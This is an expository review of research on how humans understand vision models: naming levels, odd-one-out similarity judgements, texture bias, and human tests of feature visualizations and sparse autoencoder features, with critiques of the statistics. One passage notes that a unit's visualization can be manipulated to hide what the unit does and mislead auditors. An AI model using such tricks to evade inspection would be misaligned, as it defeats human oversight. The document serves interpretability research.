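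The researchers also looked for two finer patterns from human studies. Earlier work had suggested that people use narrower names more often for artefacts than for living things. Llama gave the basic-level name for 64% of the biological images and 58% of the non-biological ones, and Molmo for 55% and 51%. For the second pattern, the researchers asked the models to name the relevant kind of expert, claim to be one, and then describe the subject. Basic-level names fell to 54% of Llama's answers and 49% of Molmo's.

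Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models acquire human categorisation behaviour from the human data they learn from, but the scoring makes this hard to judge. The researchers matched words, so "passenger plane" counts as basic if the category is "plane", although they call it a subordinate name. They also treated every answer without the category word as broader or narrower than the basic level, which would include synonyms and mistakes. The score therefore mixes the level of a name with its accuracy and wording.

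The 50% minimum for a human-like preference is also debatable. The researchers chose it because they reasoned that people use the basic-level name most often, but the most common of three options can have a share well below half, such as 40% against 35% and 25%. Molmo's 52% is hard to interpret without a count of broader and narrower names, and no people named the same images for comparison. Tanaka and Taylor's participants used basic-level names on 76% of trials outside their field, but each person named only four such pictures.

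The drop under the expert prompt is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper reports test statistics of 77 for Llama and 17 for Molmo, but its counts give about 14 and 7, which are still far beyond chance. A bigger problem is that both prompts had the same limit of 30 tokens, or word fragments, and answers to the expert prompt had to use some of them on a sentence like "I am a marine biologist". Some of those answers may have been cut off before they named the object. The prompt also changes only the model's instructions, whereas people who become experts learn new distinguishing features.

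Even a perfect naming score would not show how the model groups images. A vision-language model turns an image into embeddings before it produces words. Many different groups of images can lead to the same word, just as many of Laina and colleagues' clusters shared a caption. To learn which images a model treats as alike, researchers have to compare its embeddings with people's judgements of similarity.

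### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers often make this comparison with the *odd-one-out task*, in which a participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Guessing would match another person's choice a third of the time. Whether two images go together depends on the context the third provides. For example, a dog and a salmon belong together as animals when the third image is a boat, but if the third image is a fur hat, the dog might go with the hat.

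A model can do the task without words. For images i, j and k with embeddings z, a program computes the three dot products

z_i · z_j, z_i · z_k and z_j · z_k

and finds the largest. Those two images form the pair, and the remaining one is the odd one out. Researchers have collected 4.7 million human answers for THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used these answers to find out which properties determine image similarity for people and for VGG-16, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet. They computed the network's choices for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same objects. For each set of choices, they described every object with a short list of numbers, none negative and most of them zero, and adjusted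 the lists until they predicted the choices well. Each position in the list is a *dimension*, which ideally stands for one property, such as being food or being round. They obtained 68 dimensions for the human choices and 70 for the network's, and each set of dimensions captured more than 80% of the variation in similarity.

Two raters looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether the dimension was semantic (about what kind of thing an object is), visual, a mixture or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated the human set. The network's dimensions were more often visual or mixed, such as "green and organic", and were harder to interpret. The same bias toward visual dimensions appeared in four other networks, and also when a text model replaced the raters. So when a person and a network both pair a cucumber with a lettuce, the person may do so mostly because both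 are food, and the network more because both are green.

A dimension's highest-scoring images can share several properties, as the nine dogs on grass did, so the raters could not be sure which property the dimension tracked. Mahner and colleagues therefore tested the labels further by making heatmaps for individual dimensions and using an image generator to create pictures that scored as high as possible on them. Both seemed to confirm the labels. But a direct comparison with the human dimensions revealed substantial differences, and the network's dimensions were not as consistent as one would expect if each tracked a single property. An auditor who relied only on the top images, heatmaps and generated pictures would have been too confident in the labels.

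### Agreement at different levels

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how closely its similarity judgements matched people's, while its training data and training objective mattered much more. The networks they compared represented food and animals well but did poorly on concepts such as royal or sports-related objects.

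An overall agreement score can hide where models and people disagree. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) introduces Levels, a set of human odd-one-out judgements on three kinds of image triplet. Coarse triplets contain broadly different things, fine triplets require subtle distinctions within one category, and class-boundary triplets test where one category ends and another begins. The percentages below show how often models chose the same image as most participants. The second column shows how reliably people agreed with each other.

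| Triplets | People | Models before extra training | Models after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9 | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 |
| Fine | 65.9 | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 |
| Class boundary | 89.2 | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 |

Before the extra training, several models drew class boundaries about as reliably as people, but the weakest did little better than guessing on coarse triplets. Judging a model by its labels can mislead, because a classifier can separate lizards from ferns very well while its embeddings place lizards nearer to some plants than to other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues found this arrangement in a standard vision transformer and attribute it to similar texture, colour or background. They do not say which of the three was responsible, and finding out would require editing the photographs.

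The vision-language models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did as well as or slightly better than the better vision models on Levels, but remained well below the models with extra training. Networks trained on ecoset also had severe difficulty matching human similarity judgements. Ecoset's categories are meant to be basic-level ones, so training a network to assign everyday names to pictures evidently doesn't guarantee that it will group pictures by similarity as people do.

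In the extra training, called AligNet, the researchers first adjusted the embeddings of one large model to fit human answers on THINGS. This "teacher" reached 61.7% accuracy, against a ceiling of 66.7% set by disagreement between people. They then used it to produce similarity judgements for large numbers of ImageNet triplets, and finally trained other models to reproduce those judgements. Embeddings of images from the same basic category tended to move closer together, and those from the same broad category moved somewhat closer, with lizards ending up near other animals. Embeddings of images from different broad categories moved apart.

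After this training, the models agreed with the majority answer on coarse triplets more often than individual people agreed with each other. A majority answer tends to be easier to match than one person's answer because it averages out individual quirks. The models' uncertainty also became more humanlike. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

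An auditor should find such a model easier to predict, since "it treats this as an animal" will more often be right. But the training rewards the model for giving the same answers as people, whatever features it uses to reach them. If people group a dog with a horse and leave out a boat, the model could make the same choice using legs, fur or a field in the background, and the training would reward each equally.

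### One label, different cues

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that a person and a network can attach the same label to different cues. In the paper, a ResNet-50 labelled a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. For an image with a cat's outline and elephant skin, it still gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, followed by indri (a lemur) and black swan. People shown such images mostly go by shape, which fits Rosch and colleagues' finding that basic categories are the broadest ones whose members have similar outlines.

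Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues then trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced the original textures, so texture no longer helped predict the label. This network learned to rely on shape instead. Both networks learned the same labels, and an ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so either network can classify it correctly.

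Researchers still disagree about how strong the texture bias is in standard networks. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined where it comes from, and *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) is a recent attempt to measure and strengthen shape bias. Burgert and colleagues' measurements are evidence against the view that these networks use little besides texture. Mahner and colleagues also found dimensions in VGG-16 for round, boxy and tube-like objects, and note that a network may represent shape even if its answers to images with conflicting shape and texture don't show it. An auditor therefore can't assume that a network recognises cats by their fur, or that it recognises them by their outline.

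## Single neurons: choosing which image activates them

To find out whether a network recognises cats by their outline or their fur, an auditor can study its units one at a time. Many researchers do this with *feature visualization*, which synthesises an image to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Some of these images show recognisable eyes or dog faces. From 2020 on, researchers in Tübingen tested whether people learn anything from these images, mostly by asking participants which of two photographs activates a given unit more.

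Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across an image and record an activation at every position. The researchers treat all the activations from one filter as a single unit and average them, so each image gets one number per unit. Papers call this unit a neuron, a channel or a feature map.

### How feature visualization works

The simplest way to study a unit is to look at the photographs that activate it most. But if these all show dogs on grass, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the dogs or the grass. A synthesised image need not include grass just because dogs are often photographed on it.

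The program starts from random noise. It works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Each step replaces the image x with

x + η ∇A(x), where A(x) = (1/N) Σ a_p(x)

Here a_p(x) is the activation at position p, and A(x) is the average activation over all N positions. The gradient ∇A(x) gives the rate at which A(x) changes with each pixel, and η sets the step size.

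Without constraints, this procedure tends to produce images that look like noise. Developers add constraints that favour more natural structure, such as shifting and rotating the image a little between steps. They also generate several images at once and reward differences between them, in case the unit responds to more than one thing. The constraints make the images easier to read, but some of what an auditor sees then comes from the developers' choices and not from the unit.

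### Synthetic against natural images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a widely used version of the method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017. They applied it to Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and participants had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. The task resembles Laina and colleagues' test with clusters, except that it also shows people examples from the opposite extreme.

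Ten participants, all familiar with such networks, answered questions about 45 units. With synthetic reference images, they were right 82% of the time. With natural photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident with the photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. If participants either know the answer or guess, these scores mean they knew it on 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with natural ones.

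In a follow-up, 10 experts and 13 non-experts answered questions about 80 units. The experts did not do significantly better. When people saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 73% for natural images and about 64% for synthetic ones. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, it rose to 91% and 72%.

Natural reference images may have an unfair advantage when the query images are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain how a unit behaves on natural images. That answer is fair if the aim is to predict activations on ordinary photographs. But synthetic images were meant to separate properties that occur together in photographs, and a high score with natural images doesn't show that participants could separate them. The researchers write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and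 could not say how they had done it.

A few participants explained that if they could easily tell which query image belonged with the weakly activating images, they chose the other one.

The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the natural ones. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early to match the activations, the images showed hardly anything meaningful. The legible images therefore depend on stronger activations than photographs ever produce.

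### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Choosing between two different photographs mainly tests recognition. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested prediction instead. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Because both copies came from the same photograph, it was not enough to know, for example, that the unit responds to pictures of dogs. Participants had to know whether covering the dog's head or the lawn would reduce the activation more.

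Each square was 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the side of the image, and so covered 16% of its area. A program tried every position and kept the one that lowered the activation most and the one that lowered it least. The researchers tested 18 units of the same network, with ten photographs each. They recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five conditions, who had to pass several checks for attention. Each person saw one kind of reference image, or none:

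| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine natural photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the patch that matters most | 66–67% |

People could score 60% without knowing anything about the unit, because a square over the main object usually lowers its activation more than a square over the sky. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied pixels. With the best reference images, people scored only about four points higher than these rules, and synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs.

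Carelessness is unlikely to explain the results, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. The result for the blurred photographs is more puzzling, since these nearly showed participants the answer. The squares may explain part of the difficulty, because their fixed size and shape meant they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and the two squares could overlap. People tended to do better when the activations of the two copies differed more. Accuracy also varied a lot between units. It was high for one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, close to chance for many others, and clearly below chance for one, which suggests that participants shared a wrong idea of what that unit responds to.

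This experiment comes closer to testing whether people know what a unit relies on. But a square over a dog's head hides its shape, fur and colour together, so even a participant who is always right may not know which of these the unit needs.

### Nine models and no gain from scale

By 2023, vision models were much larger than Inception V1 and had trained on far more images. Both changes gave reason to expect their units to be easier to understand. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger models have more units. A small network may have to use one unit for several unrelated features, called *superposition*, which makes the unit hard to describe.

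*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task to compare nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about a million images, others on 400 million images with captions. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and collected 30 answers per unit from online participants. Of more than 130,000 answers in total, 76,000 passed their quality checks.

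With natural reference images, people scored around 80% for every model, and most of the differences between models were not significant. People scored lower on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. People again scored higher with natural images than with synthetic ones for every model tested with both. Synthetic images were more helpful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input than for the ordinary version, but people still did much better with natural images. The researchers did not make synthetic images for the vision transformers because they found no method they trusted.

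The 80% accuracy depends on how extreme the query images are. For two of the models, the researchers replaced the most extreme query images with less extreme ones and kept the same reference images. When the strong query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and came close to guessing with synthetic ones. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but about 12,800 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images rank higher, and the reference images came from roughly the top 180. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

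Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder test was fair because the units' activations form a single smooth peak, with no separate group of very strong responses that might follow a different rule. But a smooth distribution doesn't rule out different rules for strong and weak responses. A unit could respond most strongly to dogs and more weakly to anything brown, and still have a smooth distribution. Its top images would then mislead an auditor about most of what the unit does.

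Participants' confident answers were right more often than their hesitant ones for almost every model when the reference images were photographs. With synthetic reference images, this was true for at most two models.

### Visualizations that mislead

The legible synthetic images are unlike ordinary photographs, and a unit need not respond to them as it does to photographs. Someone could exploit this to hide what a unit does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) that one can make a unit's visualization unrelated to its normal behaviour. An auditor who looked only at the synthetic image would not notice, but could check the visualization by also measuring the unit's activations on ordinary photographs.

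Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and about $25,000. They looked for cheaper substitutes, but neither the contrast within a unit's activations nor how rarely the unit is active predicted people's scores. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an automatic measure of how alike two images look to people. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, report that this measure correlates with the human results. They also find that models differ mainly in how many very hard units they have, and that these units appear to be linked to superposition.

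An automatic score can cover far more units, but it measures the same thing as the original task. The program compares images in pairs without identifying what the nine reference images have in common. Its agreement with people shows that a score can track human accuracy without any hypothesis about what the unit responds to. It doesn't prove that people also choose by overall resemblance, since units with similar-looking images may be easier by any method.

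### VITAL and better-looking visualizations

To make better synthetic images, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations in the network's earlier layers are distributed as they are for real photographs. It does this instead of searching for the image with the highest activation. The real images used for comparison are the patches that most activate the unit, if it is inside the network, or training images of the class, if it is an output unit such as the one for "zebra".

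Copying the statistics of photographs can also copy irrelevant background, because grass behind an animal activates earlier layers too. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit being studied. In an example with a unit that detects ears, the background strongly activates one of the earlier channels but receives little relevance, so it largely disappears from the synthetic image. How well this method removes irrelevant surroundings depends on the accuracy of the relevance estimates.

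In one study, 58 participants rated how well generated images matched patches that strongly activate a unit, and they rated VITAL's images higher than those of MACO, a leading earlier method. This is partly by design, since VITAL builds its images to match the statistics of such patches. Participants also described VITAL's images of whole classes in words closer to the class name. An image that looks more like a zebra is easier to name, but the network may rely on only part of it, such as the stripes.

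Görgün and colleagues also repeated an earlier choice task with 42 participants, using nine inner units and four output units of ResNet-50. Their introduction told participants that the study was about predicting the effects of changes such as occlusions. The results were:

| Method | Inner units | Output units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 95.2% | 100% |
| MACO | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 87.3% | 90.5% |
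| DeepInversion | not tested | 100% |

The percentages for inner units are consistent with each participant having answered three questions per method, 126 in all. If so, VITAL's lead over MACO amounts to eight answers. The questions also seem to have been easy, since the 2017 method scored 87% here, compared with 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment and 67% in the occlusion task. The study is reasonable evidence that VITAL improves on earlier synthetic images. But it had no condition with natural photographs, so it is not evidence that VITAL helps people more than looking at the photographs that activate the unit.

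### Finding the answer by elimination

The strategy that a few participants described in 2020 affected the scores. Suppose the nine weakly activating images all show ears of corn, and one of the two query images does too. A participant can choose the other query image without knowing what activates the unit. Colin and colleagues tested how often this happens with two models from the scale study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

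They kept the task but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit, so participants who relied on them should have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above guessing, and their 95% confidence intervals (58.1–62.0% and 51.3–55.9%) don't overlap.

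The scale study had given ResNet-50 a score of 83% and ViT-B/32 a score of 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 gains more over its baseline than ResNet-50 does. But a model with a higher baseline also has less room to gain. One can allow for this by dividing each gain by the distance from the baseline to 100%. Colin and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it relies on rounded scores:

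| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the remaining room | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The two models are nearly equal on this measure. Moving a baseline to either end of its confidence interval changes the last row by about two percentage points, much more than the difference between the models.

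Which correction is right depends on how elimination and recognition combine. Let e be the share of trials on which a participant can eliminate the wrong image, and k the share on which the participant recognises the right one. If the two are independent and the participant guesses on the remaining trials, the score s and the baseline b are

s = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − e)/2 and b = 1 − (1 − e)/2

Solving for k gives (s − b)/(1 − b), the last row of the table. This assumes that recognition and elimination are independent, which is unlikely if some units are easy in every respect. At one extreme, people recognise the right image on every trial where they could also eliminate the wrong one. Elimination then adds nothing to the original scores, and ResNet-50 stays ahead, with k at 66% against 60% for ViT-B/32. At the other extreme, recognition works only where elimination fails, so k is twice the gain,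 or 46% for ResNet-50 and 53% for ViT-B/32, and the ranking reverses. The control did not measure how often recognition and elimination overlap, so the data are compatible with either order.

Neither the reversal nor the original ranking is therefore established. Zimmermann and colleagues had said in advance that they would consider a ten-percentage-point difference practically relevant, and these two models were three points apart. If baselines can differ by six points, small differences between the other models are also weak evidence for ranking them. The scale study still gives no sign that larger models have more understandable units. But it is weaker evidence that they don't than it first seemed, because researchers have measured the baseline for only two of the nine models, and a low baseline could hide an improvement.

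Elimination also can't explain everything people learned. Even for ResNet-50, informative images raised the score from 60% to 83%. In Borowski and colleagues' follow-up, people who saw a single strongly activating photograph, and no weak ones to eliminate with, still chose correctly 73% of the time. An auditor who learns that corn suppresses a unit also knows something about that unit, though not what it detects. The occlusion task showed no weakly activating images, so its low scores don't result from this shortcut. It also included a condition without reference images, which provided the baseline that the two-photograph task lacked for newer models.

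Colin and colleagues responded to the problem by asking people to point to a feature in a new photograph or describe it in words, instead of choosing between two images.

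## Sparse features of large vision models: pointing to them and naming them

Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two photographs. They also switched from testing neurons to testing the features of sparse autoencoders, because superposition can make a neuron hard to describe.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to unrelated things, such as dogs and snow. In the usual account of superposition, a network represents each property as a direction, meaning a particular mix of neurons. These directions overlap because there are more properties than neurons.

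Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent dogs, cars and snow. It could represent a dog as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and snow as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to dogs and snow, and the second to cars and snow. This works as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together, because a picture with both would give (1, 1), which points in the same direction as snow.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three directions from the two neurons. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write its two halves as

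z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b_pre

Here e is the model's embedding of one image patch. The first line is the encoder, which turns e into a longer list z with one activation per feature. The second is the decoder, which uses z to rebuild the embedding as ê. The matrices W hold learned weights, the terms b are offsets, and the function σ sets low values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation.

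In the example, the decoder could rebuild the snow picture from 0.7 of "dog" and 0.7 of "car", or from "snow" alone. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction ê and a small number of active features, so it favours "snow" alone. The TopK autoencoder, a common variety, limits the number of active features by keeping only the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

Nothing in this procedure refers to people. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can have many features, with few active at once and directions nearly at right angles, and still not divide images into concepts a person would recognise. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list several known failures. One concept can split across several features, and concepts that often occur together, as dogs and lawns might, can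 merge into a single feature.

The features can also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. When Colin and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders twice, 84% of the features of DINOv2, the forerunner of DINOv3, had a close counterpart in the other run, but only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 did.

### Rating features and neurons

*Choosing the Right Basis for Interpretability*, a 2024 study led by Colin, compared neurons with such "dictionary" features in convolutional networks. According to Colin and colleagues, testing only neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

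*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares sparse features with raw neurons more directly, across all layers of a vision transformer. For each layer, the researchers sampled 640 visualizations of features and neurons. Without knowing which was which, they answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the pictures made sense as examples of one thing. Sixteen non-expert students then followed the same procedure for about two hours each. Both groups rated the sparse features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

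The visualizations showed both whole images and the individual patches that activated a feature most. The patches mattered in early layers, where a feature may respond to a single patch. One feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fell neatly inside a patch. In a later layer, another responded to the foreheads of various animals. People gave lower ratings to the middle layers, where the researchers found features for concepts such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

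These ratings measure how understandable a feature seems, but testing whether participants have understood it requires asking them to make a prediction.

### Clicking where a feature responds

Colin and colleagues collected such predictions for six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from photographs with human labels. The other four are foundation models, trained on very large collections so that they can be adapted to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. The researchers trained a TopK autoencoder with K = 38 on the last layer of each model, using 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others.

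To test features with similar roles in each model, the researchers chose one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes. For each image, they took the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. This gave 1,677 trials per model, but features often repeated, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. A pilot study had shown that testing many features briefly gives a steadier average than testing a few thoroughly. However, this design provides little information about any particular feature.

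The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, each with a heatmap, and a synthetic image. In the pointing task, they then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to respond.

The score for a click, which the researchers call *localizability*, depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the percentile of the clicked pixel, meaning the share of pixels with a lower or equal value, and let p_μ be the percentile of the heatmap's mean value. The score is

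s = 0.5 − 0.5 (p_μ − p) / p_μ if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

Suppose the mean lies at the 70th percentile, as it might if the feature responds to a small region. A click at the 91st percentile covers 21 of the 30 points between the mean and the top, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. A click at the 35th percentile is halfway between the bottom and the mean, so it scores 0.25.

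The researchers describe 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a pixel of average value, which can differ from the average score for random clicks. A random click falls below the mean with probability p_μ. Clicks below the mean score 0.25 on average and the rest score 0.75, so the overall average is 0.75 − 0.5 p_μ. That is 0.40 in this example and 0.50 if the mean is at the 50th percentile. Guessing therefore scores lower on features with small, sharp regions than on diffuse ones, although the scale was meant to treat all features equally.

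People don't click at random, and someone who knows nothing about a feature may do fairly well by favouring the main object, as in the occlusion task. Colin and colleagues don't report a clicking condition without reference images, so part of a high score could come from this habit.

A click also has the same limit as a heatmap, since it marks a place and not a property.

### Describing a feature

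In the naming task, participants saw the same material, wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This task measures what Colin and colleagues call *semanticity*. They scored the 4,470 descriptions in two ways.

*Plausibility* measures whether a description fits the pictures. The researchers cut a small crop around the heatmap's peak in each of the nine photographs, embedded the crops and the description with CLIP, and averaged the cosine similarity between the description and each crop. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Descriptions paired with crops from other features scored 0.19 on average.

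*Agreement* measures how similarly different people describe a feature. It is the average cosine similarity between a language model's embeddings of their descriptions. Like De Santis and colleagues' naming score, it can be high even when all the descriptions are wrong.

Neither measure tests a description against the model. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is only a substitute for such a test. They say free descriptions can't currently be tested directly because the models provide no reliable way to check whether a sentence matches one of their features.

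CLIP was both a scorer and one of the six models tested. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other models that relate images to text, and each time ViT-B scored highest and SigLIP lowest among the five larger models.

### Supervised models ahead of foundation models

The table shows the median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100.

| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
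|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored significantly lower than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of interpretability. The gaps in plausibility matter despite their small size, because only the part of a score above 0.19 counts. Measured from 0.19, descriptions of SigLIP's features scored about three quarters as high as descriptions of ViT-B's.

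People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The confidence ratings differ by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, which is too little to show that DINOv2 gives people a strong illusion of understanding. Still, an auditor can't use confidence to tell which of these models is easier to understand. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a model of interpretable features.

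The pointing results depend on the heatmaps. The researchers made these with RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Participants learned a feature from RISE heatmaps and then had to match another RISE heatmap with their clicks, so they could have learned the method's quirks along with the feature. To check for this, the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, HSIC.

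Every model lost between 6 and 14 points, and the order changed somewhat. ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were now ahead of ViT-S (69.2). DINOv2 scored 64.9 and SigLIP 57.8, so both had low scores under both methods.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. A simpler possibility is that ViT-S and ViT-B learned from categories that people had already named. The test also selected features that help classify ImageNet images, which could favour models trained to predict labels. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary a model's training while keeping everything else the same.

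### Capability, locality and human similarity judgements

Colin and colleagues compared the interpretability scores with each model's performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet pictures, dividing scenes into labelled regions, and deciding which patches belong to the same object. None of the nine correlations was significant, and they conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent.

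Six models are too few to support that conclusion. All six correlations for the first two tasks were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −0.60 among six models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.41. The data therefore show no reliable trade-off between capability and interpretability, but they don't rule out a large one.

*Locality*, the degree to which a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of an image, did better as a predictor. The researchers measured it on each heatmap with the Hoyer metric

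H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values (none of which is negative) and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, H is 1 if a single pixel has all the activation, 0.59 if two pixels share it equally, and 0 if all four do. The metric ignores whether the active pixels are next to each other.

Across the six models, locality correlated with localizability at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82, possibly because people can more easily tell what a small, sharp region shows than what the areas marked by a diffuse response share. The locality values and the correct answers for clicking came from the same RISE heatmaps, which could inflate the correlation between locality and localizability. This is less of a problem for agreement, which is scored only from the participants'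 words.

Models were also more interpretable if their similarity judgements matched people's on broad distinctions. On THINGS, the correlations with all three measures were about 0.85. On the coarse triplets of Levels, they were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Neither agreeing with people on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, nor attending to the same image regions as people predicted interpretability.

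These results are promising but fragile. Colin and colleagues report more than 30 correlations of this kind, and one or two would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility passes a threshold lowered to account for the number of tests. Locality and agreement with human judgements may also be correlated with each other, as the researchers say, so we can't tell from six models which of them matters.

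DINOv3 is the most suggestive case because its training explicitly encourages local features, and people could point to its features about as well as to CLIP's and much better than to DINOv2's. But the two DINO models also differ in other ways. A better test would be to train two versions of one model, with and without the part of training that encourages local features, and repeat the clicking task on both.

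All of this concerns the last layer of each model. The ratings in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* were higher for late layers than for middle ones, so people might do worse on features from these models' middle layers.

### Replacing the participant with a language model

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted an automatic score from work on language models, the *Autointerpretability Score*. It tests whether a written explanation of a feature lets a reader predict the feature's activations:

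1. A captioning model describes each square of a four-by-four grid laid over an image.
2. A language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate the feature, along with the activation in each square, and writes a one-sentence explanation.
3. A language model then reads the explanation and the captions for ten new images, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random, and predicts the activation in each square.
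4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

This is forward simulation with a program in place of the person. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score to about zero, so the program's score depends on having the right captions.

One published example shows that an incomplete explanation can still score well. The feature came from a model's embeddings of bird photographs. Among the squares used to explain it, a grassy field had an activation of 5, a curled leaf 6 and a cloudy blue sky 6. The language model explained the feature as a response to green vegetation and scored 0.76 on the new images, even though the sky had activated the feature more than the grass. The feature may respond to several kinds of surroundings, or to something the captions leave out.

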